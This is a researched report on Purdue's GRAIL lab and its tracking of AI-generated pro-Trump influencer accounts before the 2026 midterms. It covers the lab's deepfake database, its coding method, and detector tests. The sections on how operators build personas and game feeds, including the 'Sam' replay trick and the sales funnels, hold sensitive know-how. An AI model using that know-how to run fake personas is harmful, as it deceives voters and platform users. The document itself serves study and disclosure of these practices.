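# The Purdue GRAIL lab's tracking of AI-generated political influencers before the 2026 US midterms

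## The lab, the accounts and the terms

In spring 2026, researchers at Purdue University in Indiana identified about a dozen TikTok, Instagram and Facebook accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary supporters of President Donald Trump. The supporters did not exist, and their faces were made with generative AI. The accounts appeared in the run-up to the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The New York Times made the finding public in mid-April in *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*. Its reporters had been following similar accounts on TikTok since January and had found far more of them. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, added several YouTube accounts to the count and also credits the Purdue group with its share of the discovery.

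In this report, an AI influencer is an invented person, or persona, who is made with generative AI and posts on social media as if real. Personas and accounts do not match one to one, so the number of accounts does not show how many personas there are or how many people run them. The Times found the same woman in aviator sunglasses and a red MAGA hat (for "Make America Great Again", Trump's slogan) on several accounts. It also followed one account whose brown-eyed brunette changed appearance six times in 37 videos, at one point becoming blonde and blue-eyed.

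### The lab and the election

Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab, or GRAIL, is a research centre in the university's political science department. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff co-direct it. According to Purdue University's profile *Kaylyn J. Schiff*, Jackson Schiff mostly uses experiments and statistics to study how citizens share information with government, and previously worked as a schoolteacher and administrator. Daniel Schiff trained in philosophy before he turned to technology policy, and was the first head of responsible AI at the bank JP Morgan Chase, according to Purdue University's profile *Daniel Schiff*.

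They started the lab in 2022. Daniel Schiff said in Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands* that most academic think tanks on AI concentrated on security, international relations or the technology itself, and he wanted room for the social and political side. By 2024 the lab had more than 40 faculty, students and affiliates from six universities, and about 15 projects besides its main archives. GRAIL says students lead much of the work as well as helping to carry it out.

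Much of the lab's output consists of collections of records. AGORA, a joint project with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gathers laws and other governance documents on AI. A survey hub collects questions about public attitudes to AI. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, covers deepfakes (synthetic images, video or sound, most often of a real person doing or saying something they did not) and cheapfakes, which people make with simple editing instead of AI. Schiff's *Research Outputs* page lists six datasets, none of them on AI influencers. As far as the public record shows, the lab has never released a dataset of the dozen accounts that outsiders could check entry by entry. Most public information about the search comes from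 the directors' statements to reporters.

They have already published a study with Natália Bueno on the "liar's dividend", the benefit a politician gets from calling a true story fake. Purdue University's *Research on the "Liar's Dividend" Gains Attention* reports that a candidate facing a real scandal can keep supporters by falsely claiming misinformation, and that this works better than apologising or keeping quiet. If this is right, a feed full of convincing fakes could do some damage even among people who never fall for one, because the fakes make a false denial easier to believe.

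The midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term and fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. According to AFP's *Fervent and fake* (2026), the 2026 midterms would decide whether Republicans kept control of Congress. AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* quoted a political scientist, Todd Belt, on the president's unsolved problems, including inflation and an unpopular war with Iran. Republican control was narrow enough that a handful of districts could decide who ran the House, so people worried about tools that might sway even a few votes.

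### How an operator makes an AI influencer

The most detailed public description of how such an account is made comes from "Sam", a pseudonymous 22-year-old medical student in northern India who created the Instagram persona Emily Hart, a blonde nurse and Trump supporter. He explained his method in KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. Nobody has tied him to the dozen accounts GRAIL tracked, and his figures are self-reported, but the steps are probably much the same for anyone using these tools.

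He first created a character with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Gemini supplied the name, suggested making her a nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City, and advised that a beautiful woman with no personality would not hold an audience. He then typed a couple of descriptions into Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, which produced enough pictures to open the account.

Making a second picture of the same invented woman used to be hard. An image generator builds each image afresh from a description, so entering the same words twice tends to produce two similar but different women. An influencer account needs the same woman in every picture, whether she is in a truck or at a shooting range. Newer tools let the operator supply an existing picture with the new instruction, and they keep the face the same. When Google released the first Nano Banana model, Fortin, Vernade and colleagues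 (2025), in *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model*, called keeping a character's appearance steady "a fundamental challenge in image generation" and presented this consistency as a feature of the model, which cost about four cents an image. Six months later Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, announced a version that could keep the appearance of up to five characters consistent at once and was available in the ordinary Gemini app.

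This step had recently become easy, which fits the age of the accounts. On nearly all those the Times examined, the first visible video was less than a year old. In The Washington Post's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*, an article about Jessica Foster, an invented soldier with more than a million Instagram followers, Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that researches deepfakes, also said the step had recently become easy. He added that the tools can place a consistent character next to real public figures, so that she seems to be at real events.

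Gemini still rendered Emily Hart's hair badly and could not quite get her eyes right, so Sam hid the errors with a MAGA cap and sunglasses, even indoors and at night. The cap also pleased the audience.

To turn a still into a video, an operator uses a program that animates the face and matches the lips to a synthetic voice. *This Week In Disinformation 19* (The Disinformation Observer, 2026) names HeyGen, D-ID and Synthesia as services that produce the face, voice and finished video in under thirty minutes. That figure is the newsletter's estimate, not a test result, but it is plausible, and these are ordinary commercial products. Operators can also change the voice. The Times found that one AI influencer, whose video Trump reposted, had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts, on 15 January, and an American one the next day. Sam thought his videos were less convincing than his stills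 and mostly used stills.

The next step is to write captions and post every day. Sam did this by hand, spending 30 minutes to an hour a day. Larger operators use software that can write the text, make the clip and upload it on a schedule. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 such TikTok accounts for a month and counted more than 43,000 posts, or roughly four a day for each account. The method is also used outside American politics. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that used synthetic news anchors and machine-written scripts to report on the war in Ukraine.

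Zuhair Lakhani told the Times that a pro-Trump avatar post probably costs $1 to $3 to generate. Lakhani co-founded Doublespeed, a start-up that sells synthetic influencers to advertisers, so he has an interest in making the business sound cheap. Even if the cost were several times his estimate, one person could afford to run many accounts.

### Other kinds of fake account

AI influencers, which are easily confused with deepfakes of politicians, depict people who do not exist. During the 2026 campaign, PolitiFact examined deepfake advertisements in which a group named Citizens for Sanity showed a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, at events that never took place. Talarico can deny such a clip, and a reporter can compare it with his record. With an invented person, there is nobody to issue a denial, and a reporter can at most find that expected records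 are missing. The Army, for example, told the Post that it had no records of a Jessica Foster.

AI personas and deepfakes can overlap. A picture of Foster on a tarmac with Trump shows an invented person and a real one in a scene that never happened. In *Pundit by Prompt*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Turner (2026) reported over 300 online assets that carried either recurring AI personas or deepfakes of public figures, so that total is not a count of AI influencers alone.

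In an article on a pro-Trump network of possibly hundreds of thousands of Twitter accounts, all created in three big batches, Fortune (2023) defined bots as fake, automated accounts. Emily Hart was not a bot in this sense, since Sam wrote and posted for her himself, and many bots have no distinct persona. But an AI influencer's operator can still use fake accounts to make the influencer look popular. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a centre that studies online manipulation, tested what commercial sellers of fake engagement could deliver and received over 100,000 units of it from more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts. Any operator could buy similar engagement, so a high like count is rather weak evidence of a human following.

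A campaign can also pay a human influencer, whose face is real and whose opinions may be too. Any deception lies in hiding the payment. In a case that is nearly the reverse of an AI influencer, "William" and "Omar", two YouTube commentators outraged by cities under Democratic leadership, turned out to be actors. They were reading scripts that a language model had apparently written or helped to write, according to Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing*.

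Accounts that use stolen photographs are the closest relative of AI-generated influencers. The OECD's *Deepfake Influencer Photos Fuel Pro-Trump Misinformation Campaign on X* (2024) records an investigation by CNN and the Centre for Information Resilience into more than 16 pro-Trump accounts that used pictures of European influencers, among them Debbie Nederlof. A victim of this kind of theft can recognise herself and complain, and a search for matching images may lead back to her. The thief also has to use or alter existing pictures (the OECD's entry describes these as AI-altered). A generated face has no rightful owner to complain, and the operator can produce as many new photographs of it as they want.

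### How an unknown account reaches strangers

Early social networks mostly showed people posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. On those networks, Emily Hart would have started with no audience and might never have gained one. TikTok, Instagram and Facebook now fill much of the feed, the stream of posts a user scrolls through, with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Software ranks these posts by how likely each one is to hold that user's attention.

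When a new account posts, the platform generally shows the post to a small number of people and records whether they watch to the end, replay, like, comment, share or follow. Together these signals are called engagement. If the post does well, the platform shows it to more people and measures again; otherwise, few others see it. The exact formulas are secret and change often, but an influencer doesn't need a large following, or to be a real person, to start reaching viewers this way.

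Sam designed posts for this test. He made reels of four to six seconds that showed Emily Hart in normal clothes, with a picture of her in a swimsuit inserted for a split second. Viewers who tried to pause on the picture missed it and replayed the clip, up to five or six times. Instagram's software counted the replays as a sign of quality. By his account, reels that would normally have drawn 200 or 300 views drew 10,000 to 50,000. He reached 1,000 followers in three weeks and about 14,000 a week later.

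Content designed to trigger these signals, regardless of its truth or worth, is called engagement bait. Much of the political language on these accounts seems to serve this purpose. AFP found that one AI-made woman on TikTok told Trump voters to "say it loud in the comments" and promised to follow them back, thereby asking for two of the signals, comments and follows. Foster's posts drew more than 100,000 comments. Some pointed out that she was AI, but even those may well have helped her, since they were still comments. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Post that the political gloss itself helps such images get into people's feeds.

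AI Forensics describes operators who "game the algorithm" by posting in bulk and seeing what catches on. When a post costs about a dollar, operators can afford for most of their posts to fail.

### Is she real, who runs her, and does it matter?

It takes separate evidence to show that an influencer is a fake woman, that she is part of a plot, and that the plot swung an election, though it is easy to infer each claim from the one before. GRAIL's directors, the two Schiffs, had argued for something similar before the accounts came to light. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, urged people to ask who created a piece of synthetic content and how it might influence viewers, as well as whether it is real.

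Whether the person is real is the easiest of these questions for an outsider to answer, because the evidence is visible in the posts: a muddled uniform, a woman ice fishing in a bikini, three different personas saying the same sentence. It is still not easy, because social media platforms share no common method for telling users that a post is synthetic, as Jackson Schiff pointed out in Utah Public Radio's *Here's how AI can misinform voters* (2026). Operators also leave labels off. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* found that the TikTok accounts in its study had not labelled half of their AI content.

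Knowing for certain whether a face is AI-generated gives almost no clue to who runs the account. A student after pocket money, a marketing firm and a foreign intelligence service could all produce the same face with the same software. University researchers see only what any user can see, such as posts, captions and who follows whom, while the platforms hold the login and device records that might identify an operator. Daniel Schiff told AFP that many of the accounts have commercial goals and use politics "as a means rather than an end", but this is a judgement about motive and doesn't identify the operators.

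Views and follower counts measure reach imperfectly, and they don't show whether AI influencers change anyone's mind or vote. One user who liked most of Jessica Foster's photographs was, according to his verified account, a Brazilian transport official, who presumably had no vote in the midterms. Many of her American followers probably supported Trump already, since the posts openly address people who do. Graphika judged in *Cheap Tricks* that the AI-enabled influence operations it had studied still reached few genuine users, but Foster's million followers suggest that reach is no longer always the obstacle. The closest evidence on persuasion came after the election, when *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported on the results of campaigns' experiments. That evidence applies only loosely to AI influencers, because viewers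 generally know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them and may not suspect the same of a friendly stranger in a red hat.

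## 2023 to 2025: the lab's database of political deepfakes

GRAIL had been collecting political fakes for nearly three years before the 2026 accounts came to light, though mostly fakes of a different kind. Christina Walker, then a doctoral student in political science at Purdue, and the two Schiffs began gathering examples for the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (PDID) in June 2023. As far as the public record shows, the lab has no separate written method for finding AI influencers, so the database is the best evidence of how its researchers spot and describe fakes.

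In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, the three founders complained that many deepfake studies were laboratory experiments using clips the researchers had made themselves. Such experiments can measure whether volunteers believe a clip, but not which fakes people come across on their own phones. Other deepfake collections existed, but their makers mostly wanted to improve detection software and had not tried to cover politics thoroughly.

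The founders borrowed the idea of an "incident" from existing catalogues of AI harms, such as the AI Incident Database, which already had more than 500 entries in 2023. Political fakes fit the format awkwardly because nobody can say which post made someone distrust an election. That person has probably seen many false posts, along with some corrections and plenty of ordinary news. So the founders recorded the features that scholars of politics and communication think matter, and hoped that later studies could use them to work out causes. Their paper won the first award for work on AI incidents from a research centre at Northwestern University. The centre's director, Kristian Hammond, said in the university's *Tracking Political Deepfakes* that such resources give policymakers "real examples of real harms". That description is a little generous, because the collection also contains many jokes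 and superhero pictures.

### How an item enters the database

The founders defined political deepfakes as those "featuring or commenting on prominent political figures", whether individuals or groups, or addressing important social issues and events. They found them through snowball sampling, in which a researcher starts with a news story about a well-known fake, follows its links to other articles and to the original posts, and then follows the links in those. The search was mostly in English. It favoured fakes that had already reached the public, which the founders wanted. The earliest items date from 2017, six years before collection began, and could presumably be found because somebody wrote about them at the time.

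Researchers, most of them students, type each entry by hand into Airtable, an online tool much like a shared spreadsheet. Schiff's website, *Daniel S. Schiff*, lists 31 contributors to the project.

By late 2025 the lab was searching more systematically. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025), whose co-authors include Walker and Daniel Schiff, describes weekly checks of five major social media platforms. The analysts use separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts because a fake aimed at conservatives may never reach a liberal's feed. They still follow major news stories, and they also add items from other collections, including those of PolitiFact, WIRED and the AI Incident Database, and forensics researcher Hany Farid's set of 2024 election deepfakes. Analysts using a Republican-leaning account would be likely to see pro-Trump AI influencers, but no public source confirms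 that the lab found its dozen this way.

In October 2025 the collection held 939 images and 502 videos. Lin and colleagues give its starting point as 2018, a year later than the founders did. The total includes cheapfakes and authentic pictures that someone had called fake, as well as deepfakes. The authentic pictures serve to record false claims of fakery, which produce the liar's dividend that the Schiffs had already studied. A researcher who collected only fakes would miss these claims.

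The database now includes an item only if a politician posted it, it shows a political figure, or it is about a politically connected event, such as an election or the response to a natural disaster. As written, this definition is slightly narrower than the 2024 one, which also included fakes that only commented on a politician.

### What the coders record

The coders follow a codebook, which are written instructions on what to record and how. The founders wanted variables detailed enough to distinguish fakes in useful ways, and clear enough that two people would reach the same answer from the same evidence. They also included some variables because they are important in theories of misinformation.

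Much of each entry is descriptive. Coders save the link and the file, write a summary, and note whether the item is an image or a video and whether it is a deepfake or a cheapfake. They also record its views, likes, comments and shares. They list the source of the fake separately from the sharer, and note the sharer's occupation and follower count. For instance, if a president reposts an anonymous fan's clip, the fan is the source and the president is the sharer. Coders also record the target and any response the target made.

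Coders record separately whether the person who posted an item presented it as real and whether it is real, since a parody can be openly fake. To judge whether an item is real, they look for visible flaws such as extra fingers, for a watermark or AI label, and for a finding by a journalist, fact-checker or forensic expert. Sometimes they can tell from known facts, as when a politician in the picture had died before the year in question.

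Other fields require interpretation. Coders choose one or more communication goals, such as political interference, damage to a reputation, emotional harm, satire, entertainment or education. They also record any harm the item depicts, which can differ from the harm it causes. A fake picture of a bombing at the Pentagon in 2023 depicted violence but caused financial harm when share prices dipped. Coders record the harm an item causes under real-world connections and cite their evidence, usually a news report. This group of fields also covers the election, war or scandal the item relates to.

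The remaining variables come from research on news and public policy. Coders assign the item to a policy sector, such as medicine or public safety, and pick a frame: human interest, conflict, economic consequences, morality or responsibility. They also record the narrative's hero, villain and plot, and the moral a viewer would draw.

### Coding a clip of an AI influencer

These variables work well for a fake of a politician but rather poorly for an AI influencer. One example is the TikTok clip that AFP described, in which an AI-generated woman in a red MAGA hat calls herself "a new follower from Texas", asks for comments and promises to follow Trump voters back. The entries below apply the variables from the 2024 paper to the details in AFP's story. They are an illustration, not GRAIL's own coding.

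| Variable | Entry for the clip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Video of a woman in a red MAGA hat addressing Trump voters | Visible in the post |
| Engagement | Views, likes, comments and shares on the day of coding | Visible in the post, though AFP gives no figures |
| Source | Unknown | AFP could not tell who runs the accounts |
| Sharer | Account name and follower count | Visible on the profile |
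| Target | Blank, or perhaps Trump voters | Inference |
| Verification | Fake, and apparently presented as real | AFP's report for the first part, inference for the second |
| Communication goal | Political interference, or simply more followers | Inference |
| Harm depicted | None | Visible in the post |
| Real-world connection | The 2026 midterms, with no reported harm | AFP's report |
| Frame | Human interest, at a stretch | Inference |
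| Narrative | Trump voters as heroes, no villain | Inference |

The easiest mistake would be to enter Texas as the source's location. Texas is part of the persona's invented biography, as New York was for Emily Hart, whose creator lived in India. Listing her nursing job as the sharer's occupation would be just as misleading.

The target is also hard to identify. A deepfake of James Talarico obviously targets Talarico, but the woman in the hat attacks nobody. Although she appeals to Trump's supporters and may be fooling her viewers, neither Trump nor the viewers are targets in the way a defamed candidate is.

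People would probably most like to know her creator's goal, but the clip contains very little evidence of it. A political organiser might ask for comments to stir up supporters, and a student might equally do so to get the platform to show his next clip to more people. The goals named in the founders' paper do not include making money or gaining followers, although the full codebook is longer and the founders expected it to change. A coder who saw only the short list might well choose political interference as the closest match. If coders did this across a few hundred clips, a moneymaking scheme would look like a political campaign.

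It is unclear whether the clip qualifies for the database. No politician posted it or appears in it, so it qualifies only if an appeal to Trump voters counts as being about an election. That seems reasonable, but another coder could disagree. The picture of Jessica Foster, the invented soldier, on a tarmac with Trump would clearly qualify. A picture of Foster alone in her uniform might not, although such pictures helped build the audience for the political ones.

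Even a correctly coded row describes only one post. An AI influencer's account may post every day for months, and much of what is suspicious appears only when the posts are compared. New York Times reporters noticed the brunette's changing face by looking through her account's videos, and found the sentence that three personas shared by comparing accounts. The videos also may not show how an account makes money. AFP found an Instagram profile that directed visitors to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500.

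An earlier case in the AI Incident Database presents the same difficulty. The database's *unknown deepfake creators* page lists "Amandine Le Pen", an invented niece of the French politician Marine Le Pen. Her TikTok account gained more than 30,000 followers, promoted Le Pen's party, the National Rally, and asked for donations. The database records all this as one incident, dated 16 April 2024. One date is enough for a single event such as a car crash or a leaked recording, but a researcher studying an account would also want to know how long it took to gain its followers and whether it asked for money before or after gaining them.

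The PDID's makers describe it as a list of incidents. A proper study of AI-generated influencer accounts would need separate, linked tables for accounts, personas and posts. It would also need to recheck each account on a schedule, because operators change names and faces and platforms delete accounts. GRAIL may have kept such records in 2026.

### Why people still do the work by hand

Coding by hand is slow, and the founders said in 2024 that they would look into automating some of it. Lin and colleagues later used the database to test whether software could at least tell the real items from the fake ones. They first had to determine which items were real, which was hard because outside fact-checkers had examined only a modest share of them and had often reached no conclusion.

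The researchers hired ten professional labellers to judge each item by eye, without looking anything up. Specialists in political deepfakes then rechecked every item that fewer than eight labellers had called fake or that at least one had called real, using fact-checking sites and their own knowledge of the events. This left 232 images and 173 videos, well under a third of the collection.

Most of those items were fake, so a program could score well by calling everything fake. One free AI model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, seems to have done this, and it was right on 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos. A useful detector should beat those figures. Four of the nine commercial image tools did, and the best, Reality Defender, scored 93.5%. None of the three commercial video tools did. Better calibration might have helped, since several tools fairly reliably ranked fakes above real images but set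 the cutoff in the wrong place, though an ordinary user has no way of knowing where the cutoff should be.

The researchers ran the commercial tests in September 2025, and both the generators and the detectors have changed since. At the time, a detector's result on one short TikTok clip was weak evidence. A person could find stronger evidence by looking through the account for signs such as an impossible uniform or a face that kept changing.

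### Gaps in the record

Somebody has to notice a fake before it can enter the PDID. In the early years this was usually a journalist, and journalists tend to write about striking fakes of famous people. The weekly checks of social media should catch more of the obscure ones, but they can't do much about a fake so convincing that neither reporters nor students suspect it. This matters more for AI influencers than for deepfakes of politicians, because an invented person has no equivalent of the staff and opponents who watch for false clips of a politician.

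The collection also leans heavily towards the United States, which is a small drawback for a study of the US midterms. According to Lin and colleagues, it still consisted mainly of English-language items in 2025, many of them American, although Schiff's website describes it as tracking incidents "globally". The founders had started with the United States because they thought they would need partners with local knowledge to cover other countries.

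The researchers at first left out audio-only recordings, partly to keep the work manageable and because people tend to believe what they see. That excluded one of the most notorious fakes of the 2024 primaries, a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. The researchers also left out the most inflammatory sexual and violent material, out of concern for the people who would have to look at it.

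Several of the database's most interesting fields depend on judgement. In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, the founders acknowledge that coding goals and harms "involves subjectivity and inference". Two people now code each incident, and a third steps in if they can't agree, which should make the entries more consistent. But two careful coders may still make the same wrong guess about what an anonymous creator wanted.

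The database also cannot show how common political deepfakes are, although its founders hoped it would help with this. They collect deepfakes but don't count the ordinary posts around them, so the share of posts that are deepfakes can't be calculated. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) measured that share in a large body of posts from platforms including X and Bluesky during Canada's federal election. On X, deepfakes received only 0.5% of all views, and about half of the deepfakes detected were harmless or unrelated to politics. The 0.5% figure is uncertain because it depends on how many deepfakes the detection method missed.

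An increase in PDID entries from one year to the next could likewise reflect more deepfakes or more searching for them. Most of the fakes that Lin and colleagues tested came from 2023 and 2024, when image generators became widely available, a presidential election approached, and GRAIL began looking for deepfakes.

### Four kinds of deepfake in the 2024 election

The database is better suited to studying what kinds of political deepfakes people make. Wack and colleagues, including both Schiffs and Walker, published a study of this in November 2025. They sorted a sample of deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election into four types, based on whether each looked realistic and whether it portrayed its subject positively or negatively.

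| Type | Realistic? | Portrayal | Share of sample | Number implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | 11.6% | 8 |
| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | 10.1% | 7 |
| Foefake | No | Negative | 34.8% | 24 |
| Fanfake | No | Positive | 43.5% | 30 |

Darkfakes are what most people picture when they hear the word "deepfake", such as a realistic clip of a candidate taking a bribe. A glowfake is just as realistic but flattering, such as a clip of a fine speech the candidate never gave. Foefakes and fanfakes aren't meant to be taken literally. A foefake might show an opponent as Darth Vader, and a fanfake might show a favourite candidate as an angel or a Marvel superhero.

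The researchers give the sample size as 70, but none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 70. The counts in the right-hand column add up to 69 and reproduce all four percentages exactly. Perhaps one item fitted none of the types. Either way, nearly four in five of the fakes were obviously unreal.

Wack and colleagues conclude that most political deepfakes are not meant to mislead. This is probably right for their sample, though they measured realism and inferred intent from it. A realistic clip may not deceive anyone if it is clearly labeled as parody, while a crude one can still spread a false story to people who recognize it as a joke but believe the accusation behind it.

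The sample is also small and was not drawn at random. Even if it were a random sample of all political deepfakes from 2024, eight darkfakes out of 69 would be consistent with a true share of about 6% to 21%. Darkfakes may be over-represented because reporters and fact-checkers look for damaging, realistic fakes. But they may also be under-represented, because the most convincing ones may have passed as real and never entered the database, while obvious fakes, such as a politician with a lightsaber, are easy to recognize.

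The researchers also found that people were no more likely to make darkfakes with newer tools than with traditional editing, and they suggest that generative AI may be less useful for deliberate deception than many had assumed. If this comparison is based on the same eight darkfakes, it is weak evidence. The tools of 2024 were also considerably worse than the later ones that kept an invented woman's face consistent across pictures.

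Their broader argument, that a fake can influence people without fooling them, is more convincing. Several fanfakes in the sample used P'Nut, a squirrel with an Instagram following whose killing by animal control officers became a cause for opponents of government overreach. The pictures linked Trump with that cause, so a viewer could warm to him without believing they were real. Politicians have since begun using all four types. Andrew Cuomo's team used realistic fakes in the New York mayoral race to attack his opponent Zohran Mamdani and to show Cuomo working various jobs around the city. The White House has posted images of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman.

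Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) reached a related view in *Generative Propaganda* after interviewing people who fight online propaganda in Taiwan and India, and people who make it in India. They found that the word "deepfakes" had an outsized effect on which threats fact-checkers, journalists and officials expected, and therefore on which countermeasures they prioritized. People who expect forged recordings of scandals may pay little attention to a cheerful AI-generated Trump supporter.

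### Where an invented supporter fits

Wack and colleagues designed their categories for portrayals of politicians, but an AI influencer usually portrays a voter. The closest category is the glowfake, which the researchers say can glorify a party as well as a candidate. The woman in the MAGA hat resembles a glowfake because she looks realistic and speaks well of her side.

But a glowfake of Trump giving a speech misrepresents Trump himself, and anyone who checks his schedule can expose it. The woman in the hat may say nothing false about him. Her videos instead mislead viewers into believing that she exists, that she voted for him and, if there are hundreds like her, that he has that many enthusiastic young supporters. A reporter could check every claim she makes, find no errors, and miss the deception.

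Sorting by post would also split one persona across several types. The picture of Foster with Trump is a glowfake. Trump posted a video in which, AFP reported, a platinum-blonde AI avatar made unfounded corruption claims against Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. The video is realistic and hostile, like a darkfake, but it shows an invented woman making accusations rather than Newsom doing something wrong. The scheme also has no place for nonpolitical swimsuit pictures, which may make up most of an influencer's posts in a week.

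Realism is also harder to judge for AI influencers than for politicians, where the question is whether the scene could have happened. An AI influencer's picture can fool many people even if it looks slightly wrong, or few even if it is quite lifelike. Justine Moore, an investor in AI companies quoted by AFP, was amazed at how many men follow influencers who are "clearly AI". Some of these men may know and not care. Wack and colleagues suggest that fanfakes can encourage parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments people form to public figures, between voters and politicians. AI influencers seem even better suited to producing such attachments, but the attachment is to the persona, and whoever runs the account can use it to promote a candidate or sell T-shirts.

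Whether an invented supporter counts as a deepfake depends on the definition, and researchers have not agreed on one. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects several definitions, including some that require impersonating a real person and at least one that covers creating convincing personas. The definition in the European Union's AI Act refers to content that resembles "existing persons", which on a strict reading would exclude a woman who resembles nobody. But it also covers existing places and events, so a picture of her at a real rally could still count.

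The choice of definition affects how far the 2024 results apply. Wack and colleagues found few realistic fakes in a collection of individual incidents, most of which had drawn attention because of the politicians in them. Almost every AI influencer is realistic by design, and such a collection would have included few of them, however many existed. The low share of darkfakes therefore does not show that invented supporters were rare or harmless in 2024.

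Wack and colleagues recommend countering glowfakes by teaching people about propaganda techniques. This may help viewers recognise that a politician's speech is too good to be true, but an AI-generated young woman who says she likes the president is easy to believe. Viewers would learn more from a notice on her profile that she is AI-generated.

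## November 2025 to March 2026: invented Trump supporters as a business

Neither of the two best-documented AI influencers of the winter of 2025–26 had such a notice on Instagram. Jessica Foster, an invented soldier, and Emily Hart, an invented nurse, both passed for real women there and directed their admirers to paid pages. Neither is known to be among the dozen accounts GRAIL found, but reporters learned far more about these two than about any of the dozen. Hart's creator also explained what he did and what he thought he was selling.

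### The soldier

Sources disagree on when Foster first appeared. The Washington Post dates her first video to Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, while Diaz (2026), in *Post-truth and beyond*, an article for Fast Company, says the profile went live on 14 December. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) uses the earlier date, but only because its filing rules favour the first harm. That date is probably right anyway, since The Daily Beast also reports that she was posting in November. By 11 March, when Diaz's article came out, Foster had a million followers, an average gain of about 9,600 a day since Thanksgiving or 11,500 a day since 14 December.

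Her first post was engagement bait. In the caption, she asked any straight man who liked an American army girl to stop scrolling and leave a heart, and the comments filled with red hearts.

More than 50 photos and videos followed, showing Foster meeting Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelensky and Melania Trump, receiving roses from Donald Trump on Valentine's Day, holding the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and invading Greenland. Other posts showed her making bawdy jokes and having pillow fights with other women soldiers. The operator kept up with the news, and showed her walking on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran. Sam Gregory of Witness told the Post that this closeness to power gave her a cachet that other beautiful women online, real or generated, lacked.

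A picture of her with Trump and Lionel Messi at a White House reception for the football club Inter Miami drew attention well beyond American politics. Spanish sports outlets wrote about it, followed by television and national newspapers in Spain and Latin America, and Diaz came across her through this coverage. Some of her million followers were therefore probably football fans or curious readers abroad. Nobody has published a breakdown of her followers by country or a check for purchased ones.

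The comments are slightly better evidence of a real audience. The Post reported more than 100,000, an average of nearly 2,000 per post, and many came from accounts with men in their profile pictures. Reports of her likes are less useful because they differ about tenfold. NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier* reports more than 30,000 likes on some photos, while The Daily Beast reports hundreds of thousands on each.

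Military veterans and users of Free Republic, a conservative forum, worked out that she was fake. Their best clue was the name tape on her combat uniform, which read "JESSICA" where a soldier's surname should be. *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025), a National Guard warning, describes the same mistake on an AI-made soldier whose tape read "Bob". Perhaps both operators gave the image generator only a first name, which it then put on the tape.

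Her posts contained many other errors. Her insignia variously identified her as a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger School and a one-star general. Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* adds that Reddit users spotted an Air Force logo where her rank should have been. Her Super Bowl picture showed the Kansas City Chiefs as one of the teams, though they had missed the playoffs. She also gave a speech to the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace.

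Most of these mistakes come from a lack of knowledge, and anyone who had served in the Army could have corrected the uniforms in minutes. The operator either didn't know they were wrong or saw no need to fix them. The mistakes don't seem to have hurt her popularity much, since the "Border of Peace" picture was her second-most-liked post.

### From free posts to paid pages

Instagram has strict rules on nudity, so operators who want to sell sexual pictures use it to advertise. They attract an audience with free posts and link from their profile to another site, where the few followers who are interested can pay. Marketers call this a sales funnel, and many real performers use one.

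Foster's profile had two lines, "america first" and "yes i have one", with a finger pointing down to her page on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography. Joining the page was free, but the operator made money from foot-fetish pictures and from tips, which Diaz reports could pass $100 on a single post. The Daily Beast, relying on the same article, reported the figure as hundreds of dollars per post. The operator's identity and total earnings are unknown.

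The page made her seem close to subscribers, listing her as 2.9 miles from each one, wherever he was. Her biography said she was new to this and answered every message, but asked for patience because she was "not a robot". Men who had left hearts on Instagram and heard nothing back could pay there for what looked like a reply.

OnlyFans, which requires every creator to be a verified human adult, removed Foster. The operator moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that accepts AI models and labels them "generated or enhanced". The new page drew more than 10,000 likes within days. Fanvue's visitors had a notice that Foster's Instagram followers never got, although her biography still said she was not a robot.

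After the Post sought comment, the operator put up one more picture on Instagram on Wednesday 18 March, showing Foster aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Instagram removed the account the next day, according to La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that the account had broken its policies, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, but the coverage does not identify the rule. Other accounts soon appeared with the same pictures. The operator lost a million followers, but anyone who had saved the images could start again with them.

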